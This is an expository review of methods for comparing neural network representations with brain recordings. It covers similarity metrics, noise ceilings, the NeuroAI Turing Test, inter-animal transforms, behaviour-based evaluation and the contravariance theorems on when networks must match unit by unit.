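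In a harder test, the researchers tried to determine only whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, excluding networks of the same design as the target. Scores did not differ significantly between the two families for 15 of the target layers under CKA and for ten under regression. Scores also varied widely within each family, so a study with only a few networks of each type could easily favour the wrong type.

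The target was also harder to identify with images of textures and noise, which Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2, than with images of objects or natural scenes, even in early layers. This may be partly because there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of every other type.

Han and colleagues found that both metrics usually identified the right design, more reliably in deeper layers. However, AlexNet predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet trained from a different starting point. Researchers may therefore be able to learn little more about a network's design from regression, even when its scores leave much of the brain's response unexplained.

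These tests used noiseless responses. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* added realistic noise, but it used behavioural rather than neural data, consisting of about 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. For each of 20 vision networks, the researchers fitted a linear map from the final layer so that the resulting similarities between pictures predicted people's choices. Each fitted network then generated a set of artificial choices with as much randomness as people show. The researchers refitted all 20 networks to each set and checked whether the network that had generated it predicted it best.

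With a few thousand training judgements, the network that had made the judgements scored highest less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The success rate stayed below 50% with 100,000 judgements and below 80% with 4.2 million. Reducing every network to 500 components did not help, so the number of fitted weights does not explain the errors. One version of CLIP was repeatedly mistaken for the source of other networks' judgements.

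The fitted map seems to be part of the problem. It moved every network's geometry towards the human one, and the networks it changed most were typically harder to recover. Restricting the map made the right network easier to identify but all the networks worse at predicting people's real choices. A researcher who always picks the most predictive procedure will therefore tend to pick one that is poor at telling networks apart.

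The researchers state that they cannot infer from their results how large this trade-off is for neural data. Each behavioural judgement is one of three answers, whereas a recording gives graded responses from many neurons to every image.

### The same geometry from differently organised units

Two systems can have exactly the same geometry even if their units specialize differently. Suppose one system has four units that respond like x1, x1, x2 and x2, where x1 and x2 are the responses from the four-stimulus example. These units form two groups of specialists. Another system has units that respond like x1, (x1 + x2)/√2, x2 and (x2 − x1)/√2, which are spread evenly between the two response types. Every distance between stimuli is the same in both systems, so CKA, Procrustes and RSA with Euclidean distance all give a perfect match.

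Bertram and colleagues describe this kind of difference with an encoding manifold. RSA represents each image as a point positioned by the neurons' responses to it. An encoding manifold instead represents each neuron as a point positioned by its responses to the images, so neurons with similar tuning are close together. Neurons in the mouse retina form clusters that correspond to known cell types, while those in mouse V1 form a continuum.

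To test whether the usual metrics detect such differences, the researchers trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra training term made the response profiles of units that preferred the same digit more similar. Each group contained 20 networks and was about 98.5% accurate. The researchers compared the groups using the usual metrics and Gromov–Wasserstein similarity, which measures how well the distances between units in one system can be matched to those in another.

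| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The first four rows show similarity to ordinary networks. Only the Gromov–Wasserstein score changed significantly. The clustered networks also used more separate sets of units for different digits, and units that preferred the same digit were more strongly linked to one another.

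We should partly expect unchanged scores from metrics that ignore rotations. The experiment also shows that training can produce a difference these metrics miss without affecting accuracy, and that differences in behaviour can accompany it. But the difference on blurred digits was small, and the extra training term could have caused it in some way other than by clustering the units. The researchers computed the similarity scores only on ordinary test images, so RSA might have detected a difference on blurred ones.

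Bertram and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons in a population had close to the maximum similarity to the full population. RSA and CKA were near the maximum both for subsets spread across the whole encoding manifold and for subsets concentrated in a few parts of it. However, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.20 for striped patterns in VISp when the neurons came from only a few parts of the manifold.

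Gromov–Wasserstein similarity distinguished the two kinds of subset every time. This is weaker evidence for the metric than the digit experiment, because the researchers had chosen the spread-out subsets to cover the manifold and they used the metric to measure that coverage. They do not think their results invalidate RSA or CKA. An area that reads only weighted sums of these units could extract the same information from either kind of network, so whether the difference matters depends on whether the question is about information or circuits.

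### Prediction as a proxy

In *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues draw a more sweeping conclusion about regression. They object that predictivity is only a proxy for a good model, and they argue that the field illustrates Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. In their view, researchers seeking high scores have mostly rediscovered which properties suit linear regression. A sister version, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, makes the milder claim that researchers overuse the method and need a wider range of approaches.

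An earlier dispute concerned grid cells, neurons outside the visual cortex that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Some researchers had proposed that grid cells arise because the brain needs to track the animal's position from its own movements. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the use of deep networks to support such claims. According to Schaeffer, networks trained to track position in this way did not develop grid-like units unless researchers introduced them through an unrelated mechanism. Other researchers, including Surya Ganguli and Daniel Yamins, defended the original hypothesis in a response.

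Scores for the visual cortex reflect more than the biases of regression. In the hybrids that Canatar and colleagues tested, training improved the score for IT mainly by aligning the network's components with the neural signal. This alignment depends on both the network and the brain, but it is far from enough to show that they share a mechanism.

The best reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that prediction is still necessary, because a model that cannot predict a neuron's responses is missing something. Han and colleagues describe ranking models by their agreement with recordings as the first step in verifying or falsifying them, to be followed by separate tests of their architecture. But scores depend on the number of training images, so a low score counts against a model only if more images would not raise it.

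A more demanding test is to use a model to design images that should drive a neuron strongly, then show them to the animal. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* explains why a model that predicts well may fail this test. Suppose two features always occur together in natural photographs, but the neuron responds to only one of them. Regression can give weight to either feature without changing its predictions for photographs. An image designed to contain only the wrong feature would not drive the neuron, revealing a difference between the model and the neuron that no score on ordinary photographs could show.

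## Choosing a metric by how brains match each other and by behaviour

Tests with known networks can reveal that a metric is unreliable, but not which differences between a network and a brain should count. Some researchers propose deciding this by comparing brains with each other, so that a difference found between two healthy monkeys would not count against a model. Others propose using behaviour, so that a good metric gives low similarity scores to systems that classify the same images differently.

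### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, extend the idea to internal responses. A model passes their test if it is as similar to a brain as another brain is. The full test covers behaviour too, but researchers can also apply it to a single brain area:

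1. Choose a metric and use it to compare every pair of animals.
2. Use the same metric to compare the model with each animal.
3. Check whether the two sets of scores differ, using a statistical test that does not assume a particular distribution.
4. Pass the model if the difference is not significant and the model's scores are not systematically worse.

Step 3 is easy to pass with few animals. Two monkeys, a common number in electrode studies, give two scores between animals (one in each direction) and two between the model and an animal. Even if both of the model's scores are lower, a two-sided rank-sum test cannot give a p-value below 0.33, so the outcome depends entirely on the comparison of averages in step 4. Feather and colleagues reply that every empirical science works with finite samples. Passing means only that the data so far cannot rule the model out.

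Noise can also make the test too easy. Suppose two animals share the same signal, but half the variance in each recording is independent noise. The two recordings then correlate at 0.5. A network has no noise, so if its responses correlate at 0.7 with the true signal, they correlate at 0.7 × √0.5, or 0.49, with either recording. The network therefore matches one animal's recording almost as well as the other animal's recording does, although it captures only about half of the signal's variance.

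Feather and colleagues therefore divide each score by the square root of the product of two reliabilities. One is how well a neuron's responses agree between two halves of the trials. The other is how well the predictions agree when researchers fit the map separately to each half. In the example, the correction raises the animals' score to 1 and the network's to 0.7.

By this standard, the best models reach about 90% of the animal-to-animal level on the IT recordings behind Brain-Score, and nearly 90% in mouse visual cortex. They fall far short of that level on recordings from the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex, made during a task that involved predicting how a scene would unfold. Feather and colleagues conclude that the classic IT benchmark is close to saturated and that the field needs harder ones. They also object to Malhotra and Bowers's background swap, because IT itself responds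 to backgrounds.

As with any brain-to-brain ceiling, the result depends on the metric. Feather and colleagues recommend the strictest one that suits the scientific question.

### Maps between animals

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose using comparisons between animals to decide how strict a metric should be. Their inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of maps that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. One set of maps is stricter than another if the other contains all of its maps and more. For example, one-to-one pairings of neurons are stricter than linear maps because the pairings are only some of the linear maps.

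Any two animals can be compared in both directions, so the researchers also map models in both directions. Unlike ordinary linear predictivity, this lowers a network's score for having features that the brain lacks. In the earlier example of a network with units x1 and x2 and a brain with only x1, predicting the brain from the network gives 100% and predicting the network from the brain gives 50%, so the average is 75%.

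Nobody can search every possible set of maps, so Thobani and colleagues compared a handful of candidates on two measures. Predictivity is how accurately a map predicts the responses of the same area in another animal to held-out images. Specificity is how well the resulting scores separate different areas while grouping recordings of the same area. They measured it with the silhouette score,

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)),

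where a(i) is the average dissimilarity between recording i and the same area in other animals, and b(i) is its average dissimilarity to all other areas. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means none.

The strictest candidate was soft matching, a method by Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams that pairs single units even when the two populations differ in size. Each of the N units in one system has a total weight of 1/N to distribute among the M units of the other, each of which must receive 1/M. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between their responses, the score is the highest possible value of

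Σᵢ Σⱼ TᵢⱼCᵢⱼ.

For example, suppose one system has two units that respond like x1 and x2, and the other has three that respond like x1, x1 and x2. All of the x1 unit's weight of 1/2 can go to units that match it perfectly. The x2 unit also has a weight of 1/2, but only 1/3 can go to its perfect match. The remaining 1/6 must go to an x1 unit, with which it has zero correlation, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. Soft matching therefore depends on the proportions of different kinds of unit as well as their tuning.

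One might expect the strictest map to be the most specific, but specificity also requires recognising the same area in different animals. Some made-up numbers, with 1 − R² as the dissimilarity, show how a map can be too strict or too flexible:

| Map | R² for the same area | R² for different areas | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Intermediate | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
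| Very flexible | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The very strict map gives low similarity even between two recordings of the same area. The very flexible map predicts the same area slightly better than the intermediate map does, but it also predicts the wrong areas much better.

### The zippering effect

Thobani and colleagues first tested the candidates on artificial "animals", where they could record every unit. These were copies of an AlexNet that earlier work had developed as a model of mouse visual cortex. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. They compared the copies' responses to 10,000 photographs, using 80% of the photographs to fit the maps and 20% to test them.

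A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then passes the sum through an activation function, a fixed curve that determines its output. These networks used the softplus function,

softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ),

which is close to zero for very negative sums and rises almost in a straight line for large positive ones.

In the middle layers, ridge regression predicted one copy's outputs from another's only moderately well. But the weighted sums, before the activation function, were close to linearly related at every layer. The copies diverged at each activation function and converged again at the next layer's sums. The researchers call this the zippering effect.

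The activation function can change how well a straight line relates two units' responses. Suppose a unit's weighted sums for three stimuli are −2, 0 and 2, and a unit in another copy of the network has sums of 2, 0 and −2. Multiplying by −1 turns one set into the other. After softplus, the outputs are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 for the first unit and 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13 for the second, and the best straight line explains only 78% of the variance.

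The Zippering Transform recovers the simpler relationship in three steps:

1. Apply the inverse of softplus, ln(eʸ − 1), to the first copy's outputs y to recover its weighted sums.
2. Use a fitted linear map to predict the second copy's weighted sums.
3. Apply softplus to the predictions.

The transform predicted the same layer in another copy substantially better than ridge regression did. The researchers trained a seven-layer network on a million response patterns to estimate how well any map could do. This network was not much better than the transform at predicting the same layer, and it separated the layers less well because it was better at predicting the wrong ones.

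Soft matching had low predictivity and low specificity. It even rated layer 2 as more similar to layer 4 than to layer 3. The Zippering Transform was also more specific than RSA.

These copies were an easy case because they shared a design and an activation function that the researchers knew exactly. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that varying the random starting weights may poorly represent how real brains differ.

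### Mice and people

The weighted sum roughly corresponds to a real neuron's synaptic input, and the output to its firing rate. Experimenters usually record only the firing rate, and the exact curve relating it to the input is unknown. For real data, the researchers therefore replaced the first step with a transformation that makes each neuron's responses more bell-shaped, and used an exponential curve in the last step.

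They applied this version to electrode recordings from six visual areas in 31 mice, which saw 118 stimuli 50 times each. It predicted a held-out mouse's responses better than ridge regression, which did much better than soft matching. Soft matching also had lower specificity than either of the other two. The specificity results are harder to interpret in mice than in the artificial copies, because neighbouring mouse areas may respond similarly, and a metric that correctly captures this similarity will get a low silhouette score.

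The human data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large fMRI collection, and covered 1,000 images and seven visual areas. Ridge regression did best on both measures. Even a moderate increase in strictness, restricting the regression to a few non-zero weights, lowered performance on both. Zippering did not noticeably improve predictions, perhaps because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons.

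Mapping in both directions also changed which models looked best. Earlier work had compared ordinary networks with topographic ones, whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex and whose training encourages neighbours to respond alike. Linear regression from the models to the brain barely distinguished the two kinds of network, but one-to-one matching favoured a topographic network. Ridge regression from the brain to the models also favoured topographic networks, and separated the models much more clearly than soft matching did.

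This is useful evidence for topographic networks, but it may overstate their advantage. A network whose units all responded like x1 would be very easy to predict from any brain that encodes x1. Making neighbouring units respond alike could raise a network's score in the same way, by reducing the number of directions in which its responses vary. The researchers also could not correct for noise in the voxels used as predictors.

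### Disagreement about which metrics separate brain areas

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* used the same human dataset and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In data from four people, RSA and soft matching separated ten regions from one another more reliably than linear predictivity did.

One likely reason is that this study fitted its linear maps by ordinary least squares, which doesn't penalize large weights. Five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 images leaves 800 for fitting, so when a region has several hundred voxels, the regression can easily fit noise. Thobani and colleagues used ridge regression, which limits this problem.

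Researchers who choose a metric by its specificity also have to choose how to measure specificity, and that choice may change which metric scores best. The study's measures included d′, the difference between average similarity within a group and between groups, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Suppose the very strict map's scores from the earlier table, 0.20 and 0.10, both vary by 0.02. Its d′ is then 0.10/0.02, or 5. If the intermediate map's scores of 0.90 and 0.50 vary by 0.10, its d′ is 0.40/0.10, or 4. The strict map has the higher d′ even though its silhouette score is only 0.11, compared with 0.80 for the intermediate map.

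The same study found that combining metrics separated brain regions better than any single metric did. It turned each metric's scores into a network of links between regions, then strengthened the links that several metrics supported. The combined scores also ordered the regions more clearly along the ventral stream.

Electrode recordings from people offer some support for metrics that compare geometry. Lipman, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in the human visual cortex*, used recordings from 19 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons and had viewed pictures from categories such as faces, houses and tools. For each pair of patients, the researchers fitted a one-to-one pairing of electrode contacts, a rotation and a general linear map, then tested each on held-out pictures.

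The general linear map necessarily fitted the training pictures best, because it has the most freedom. On held-out pictures, the rotation did better than this map in 9 of 12 comparisons across categories and picture sets, and clearly better than the pairing. Lipman and colleagues conclude that people's visual systems share mainly the relations between stimuli, which a rotation preserves.

The advantage over linear maps is weak evidence for this, because the linear maps were fitted to too little data. Each picture set contained at most 60 pictures, and the study's total of 244 contacts includes some twice, once for each set the patient saw. Between two patients with eight contacts each, a general linear map has 64 adjustable numbers, while a rotation has 28. A penalised regression, or the same regression with thousands of pictures, might have matched or beaten the rotation. The result does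 show that the best map between two brains depends on how much data there is to fit it.

Acosta, Conwell and colleagues used an anatomical standard, judging metrics by how well they reflect the layout of the cortex. They found that first-order metrics, which compare responses directly rather than through tables of distances, gave the most consistent results across individuals.

### Each region's pattern of similarity to the others

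A model can match V1 well for the wrong reason if it matches every other region equally well. Höfling and colleagues developed alignment pattern analysis to detect this, using the 47 models and ten people described earlier. They measured how similar one person's V1 is to each of 19 regions in another person's brain, and did the same for every other region. Each region's list of scores is its alignment pattern. They then correlated each model layer's pattern with the pattern of the brain region it was supposed to match.

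Suppose V1 in one brain scores 1.0 against V1 in another, 0.5 against V4 and 0.2 against a face-selective region. A model layer that scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 against the same regions has nearly the same pattern, with a correlation above 0.99. A layer that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 matches V1 equally well, but its pattern correlates with the brain's at −0.37.

The patterns were consistent across people and differed between regions. In six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections to other regions more than chance would predict. Those connections were estimated from brain scans of 1,065 people. But no model reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. Even the top-scoring V-JEPA 2 models matched the patterns poorly for most regions. Requiring both a top score and a top pattern match left far fewer candidate models.

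The method only partly captures the idea behind it, that a good model of V1 should be bad at predicting higher areas, because a correlation ignores how large the differences between regions are. A layer that scores 0.80, 0.75 and 0.72 in the example correlates perfectly with the brain's pattern, although it matches the face region almost as well as V1. The researchers also chose each model's layer by its score against the region, so a different layer might have matched the brain's pattern better.

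Höfling and colleagues also ran the basic NeuroAI Turing Test. The best models reached the brain-to-brain level in almost all regions under regression, but not under RSA. One possible reason, given earlier for such gaps, is that the models have the brain's features in the wrong proportions.

Another is that the brain-to-brain level was too low for regression. The researchers measured that level by predicting one person's responses from another's, so the predictors were noisy, unlike a model's features. When they averaged nine people's responses to predict the tenth's, the level was substantially higher, and they suggest this higher level may be a more meaningful target.

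### Noise ceilings from different people

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, explain mathematically why a noise ceiling estimated from several people tends to be too low. One common method correlates each person's responses with the average of everyone else's. But the same voxel may mix the signals that a video evokes in different proportions in different people. With many people, the estimate approaches the true ceiling multiplied by the cosine of the angle between one person's mixture and the average mixture.

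If one person's voxel follows only the first of two equally strong, unrelated signals, while the average follows both equally, the cosine between the voxel and the average is 0.71. A true ceiling of 0.60 would then appear to be 0.42. A model with a separate map fitted to each person could correctly score above 0.42.

Another method predicts one person's responses from a growing number of others and extrapolates to an infinite number. It assumes that the score levels off quickly, and it ignores the error from fitting many weights to limited data. Both lower the estimated ceiling, which may be why so many published models have exceeded such ceilings. Feather and colleagues suggest that a model may also outscore another brain because it resembles the average brain more than any individual brain does.

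When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the raw score divided by that bound, capped at 1. For a raw score of 0.30 and a bound of 0.42, the interval is 0.30 to 0.71. A range this wide makes it hard to claim that a model has reached the limit of the data.

The right ceiling also depends on the question. These estimates are meant to include everything reproducible in one person's responses, even what is specific to that person. Maier and colleagues note that if researchers want to know whether a model captures what brains have in common, only the shared signals should count, and the true ceiling is lower.

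More data can help separate noise from real differences between individuals. Feather and colleagues describe an analysis of mouse visual cortex in which the estimated similarity between animals approached 1 as the number of neurons increased, and did so faster for electrode recordings than for calcium imaging. If similarity levels off below 1, the gap probably reflects real differences between animals.

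Researchers have begun to use these standards outside vision. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) requires language models to predict brain responses, reproduce brain-to-brain patterns and score comparably to the reliability of the recordings. It does not treat the NeuroAI Turing Test as a settled standard.

### Behaviour as the standard

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, judged metrics by whether they track differences in behaviour. They reasoned that if a metric gives high scores to systems that do different things, researchers cannot safely use its scores to infer what a brain area is for.

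They compared 19 vision networks on 20 image sets, including silhouettes, stylised photographs, faces and flowers. For each network, they trained a linear classifier, usually on the responses of the next-to-last layer, and recorded its answers to new images. They then measured how similar each pair of networks was in behaviour, for example by whether the two made the same mistakes. Finally, they correlated these behavioural similarities with the scores from each metric:

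| Metric | Correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The metrics that compare geometry did best. Linear predictivity did poorly, partly because trained networks can predict the responses of untrained ones well even though the two behave very differently. Linear predictivity separated trained from untrained networks with a d′ of 0.55, compared with 3.73 for Procrustes.

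Soft matching best separated convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61, but the networks' behaviour hardly reflected that distinction. The best behavioural measure separated the two types with a d′ of only 0.61, while every behavioural measure separated trained from untrained networks with a d′ of at least 1.68. Soft matching may therefore be a better choice for studying how a system is built than for studying what it does.

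The behavioural measures also agreed with one another more (average correlation 0.85) than the similarity metrics did (0.58). This makes behaviour a relatively stable standard, since the result depends less on which measure researchers choose.

The untrained networks may account for much of the ranking. The three metrics that tracked behaviour best were also the best at separating trained from untrained networks. If four of the 19 networks were untrained, 60 of the 171 pairs would combine a trained network with an untrained one. Those pairs would be enough to produce a high correlation even if a metric could not rank the trained networks by behaviour. Repeating the analysis with only trained networks would show whether Procrustes and CKA also detect the smaller differences that matter when comparing good models of the brain.

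Bo and colleagues point out that their results also depend on using a linear classifier with access to every unit to read out behaviour. If the brain instead reads from a few neurons, the tuning of single units would matter more, and metrics such as soft matching might track behaviour better. The study included no brain recordings, so it cannot show which kind of readout is more realistic.

### The same behaviour from different representations

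Behaviour cannot fully determine the right metric, because systems that behave identically can represent their inputs differently. Almudévar and Ortega show that similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for similar function. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much the hidden layer's representations can vary in a two-layer linear network without changing the network's behaviour. Such a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix to get the hidden layer's responses, then multiplies those by a second matrix to get the output.

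They derived equations for every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task as well as possible. In one example, the network had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy of categories. They could arrange the hidden layer's responses to the items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs. RSA on that layer would not reveal the hierarchy that the network had learned.

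Requiring the network to generalise well, or to tolerate noise in its inputs, did not remove this freedom. Requiring it to tolerate noise in its weights did. A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows why. If its two weights are w₁ and w₂, the output is w₁w₂ times the input, so weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as 0.1 and 10. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to each weight gives the output an error variance of about

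σ²(w₁² + w₂²)

for an input of 1. This is 2σ² for the balanced weights but 100σ² for the unbalanced ones. Among networks that compute the same function, those least affected by such noise have the smallest total squared weights. In the two-layer linear case, all these networks have the same table of similarities between stimuli, and only a rotation or reflection separates their hidden responses. Simulations by Braun and colleagues suggest that the same principles hold in nonlinear networks.

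This gives a possible reason to prefer metrics that ignore rotations but not stretching. Synapses change over time and transmit unreliably, so brains may face a similar pressure towards representations that tolerate changes in their connections. If they do, we could learn more about function from the geometry of a brain area's representations than from the geometry of a network trained without that pressure. Nobody has yet shown that the pressure is strong enough in the visual cortex to make two brains that solve the same task adopt the same geometry.

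## When a hard task might make the choice of metric matter less

If every network that solves a difficult visual task ended up with nearly the same units, strict and lenient metrics would give similar results, and the choice between them would matter much less. Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi argue for roughly this conclusion in *Contravariance Theory*. They prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that match under a lenient linear comparison must also match unit by unit.

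### Tuning that recurs across systems

Metrics that ignore rotations treat the tuning of single neurons as arbitrary. If it were, randomly rotating one animal's responses would not make its neurons match another animal's any worse. In the four-stimulus example, such a rotation lowered the one-to-one correlation from 1 to 0.71. When tuning directions recur across systems, researchers call them privileged axes.

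In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for such axes in several kinds of neural data and in convolutional networks. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also had practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring. Comparing axes helped distinguish some models of the brain that standard metrics barely separate.

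Axes can be consistent without matching closely. In Thobani and colleagues' mouse data, pairing single units by soft matching gave much less accurate predictions than ridge regression did.

Some neurons prefer faces, places or food, perhaps because these categories matter to people, but artificial networks also develop units that prefer particular categories. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activation functions could be the cause. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. It acts on each unit separately, so its effect depends on the axes. For example, if two units have values of 1 and −1, ReLU gives (1, 0). If we rotate the values by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1).

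The researchers trained 180 networks to classify CIFAR-10 images. They also trained each network to raise or lower one layer's soft matching score (the metric from *Soft Matching Distance*, 2023) with the same layer of a reference network. At every layer, networks trained towards the reference's axes classified images more accurately than those trained away from them, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

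This fits the hypothesis that some axes help a network perform its task, but the experiment did not isolate the axes. A soft matching score also falls when a layer loses information or changes its geometry, and either could have lowered accuracy. A cleaner test would change the axes while holding the geometry fixed.

### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle as an informal explanation of why unrelated systems would develop the same axes. Among networks of a given size, fewer can solve a hard task than an easy one, so two networks that both solve the hard task are more likely to be alike. For example, many different networks can tell a circle from a square on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories regardless of the object's position, size and lighting.

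If "harder" means that every solution to the hard task also solves the easy one, the hard task cannot have more solutions than the easy one. But those solutions need not be similar, since a task could rule out most networks and still leave two very different ones. A solution shared across species also doesn't prove that the task required it. Monkeys and humans might have similar visual areas because they inherited them from a common ancestor.

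Nayebi proved earlier that two minimal systems that perform almost perfectly on the same tasks must have an invertible map between their representations. Such a map is only weak evidence of similarity, because it can be arbitrarily complicated. The newer theorems give conditions under which the map is linear and also pairs individual units.

### From linear agreement to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi compare networks by their units' weighted sums, before the activation function. Let z_P(x) be the list of sums in one layer of network P for image x, and z_Q(x) the list for network Q. They define two kinds of alignment:

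- **Weak alignment:** z_Q(x) = T z_P(x) + a for every image, with the same matrix T and constants a throughout. The map must also lose no information. A map of this form, linear plus a constant, is called affine.
- **Strong alignment:** every unit in P has its own partner in Q, and the partner's sum is a fixed multiple of its own. For softplus units, the two sums must be identical.

The theorem requires weak alignment in two adjacent layers because weak alignment in one does not imply strong alignment, as the four-stimulus example shows. Suppose P's sums are x1 and x2, and Q's are the same sums rotated by 45 degrees.

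| Stimulus | P's sums | P after ReLU | Q's sums | Q after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| B | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| C | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
| D | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1.41) | (0, 0) |

Before ReLU, a rotation turns P's sums into Q's. After ReLU, Q responds identically to C and D, but P does not. If P's next layer also responds differently to C and D, the next layers of P and Q cannot be weakly aligned.

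The general proof for ReLU uses the kink in its graph at zero, where it changes from flat to upward-sloping. If we plot the next layer's response against the current layer's sums, each unit creases the surface along the line where its own sum is zero. An affine map can stretch or tilt this surface, but it cannot remove or move a crease. The creases from P and Q must therefore coincide, and two sums that are zero along the same line are multiples of each other. Softplus has no kink, so its proof uses the function's curvature instead.

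The argument applies only to units that the task uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if its weighted input sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. If the sum is always positive, ReLU has no effect and the unit creates no crease.

Let d be the number of units in P's layer. Let m be the smallest number of used units in that layer with which any network of the same general design could solve the task to the required accuracy. Then

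share of P's units with a partner in Q ≥ m/d.

If the task requires at least 80 units, at least 80% of the units in a 100-unit layer have partners. In a 400-unit layer, the guarantee drops to 20%, although the actual share may be higher.

Nobody knows m for a real visual task. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating it by removing units or retraining narrower networks. But a network that still performs the task with 80 units shows only that m is at most 80, whereas the guarantee requires proof that no network could do so with fewer.

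They expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, because larger networks keep improving and so seem to use their extra units. But in the CIFAR-10 network that Raghu and colleagues studied, 25 directions of a 512-unit layer gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer, which is some evidence for a low m/d. This evidence isn't conclusive, because computing 25 useful directions may take many more than 25 ReLU units.

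Real networks are also never exactly aligned. An approximate version of the theorem subtracts a penalty:

share ≥ m/d − e²/(κ²d),

where e combines the errors of the affine maps in the two layers, and κ depends on the family of networks and on how closely two units must agree to count as a match. With m = 80, d = 100 and e = 1, the guarantee is 76% if κ is 0.5, but there is no guarantee at all if κ is 0.1. The paper proves that κ is greater than zero but does not calculate it for any real network.

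### How agreement spreads upstream

A further theorem requires weak alignment only at the last layer being compared. That layer's sums are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so two networks that agree there have two formulas for the same function. If neither formula has redundant units, the two must almost always use the same units, apart from scale. The previous layer therefore matches unit by unit, and the same argument applies one layer further back. Yamins and Nayebi had long suspected that such a theorem was true and found its key steps while working with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro.

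If the conditions hold, the theorem helps explain why early layers of networks trained only to label photographs develop edge detectors like those in V1. The task directly constrains the last layer, which in turn constrains the earlier layers.

The argument fails if a network has superfluous units. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so a pair of ReLU units can reproduce its input. Two networks could therefore compute the same function even if only one contained such pairs. For this reason, the theorem covers only minimal networks, which have no superfluous units. The remaining exceptions require exact coincidences among the weights, which would have zero probability if the weights were spread evenly over all possible values.

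Training does not choose weights in that way, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours the exceptions. A network could also cause trouble by being close to an exception, because small errors may then grow rapidly from layer to layer. In the approximate version of the theorem,

share ≥ 1 − e²L₁²L₂²…/((1 − θ)²d),

where e is now the error at the last layer, θ is the required accuracy of a match, and each L limits how much the error can grow in one step upstream. Suppose d is 100, θ is 0.9, e is 0.1 and every L is 2. The guaranteed share is 96% one layer back, 84% two layers back and 36% three layers back. At four layers, the guarantee is gone.

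The zippering effect that Thobani and colleagues observed allows a partial test. Yamins and Nayebi take the divergence between network copies at each activation function as a sign that the task uses these functions. But the divergence also suggests that many units lacked partners. Strongly aligned softplus units have identical sums and therefore identical outputs, so the copies would not have diverged if every unit had had a partner.

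Soft matching also gave poor predictions, so the copies' units were far from matching one to one, even though their sums were close to linearly related at every layer. Perhaps the task required only some of the units, or small errors in the linear fit weakened the guarantee. Either way, researchers can't safely infer that individual units match from linear agreement as close as they typically find.

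In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. No activation function acts on the individual numbers in the stream, so the theory gives no reason for them to match between networks. Linear agreement can still spread through the stream to earlier layers. The unit-by-unit result applies instead to the hidden units of the small networks inside each layer, and a corresponding result applies to the attention heads, which combine information across tokens.

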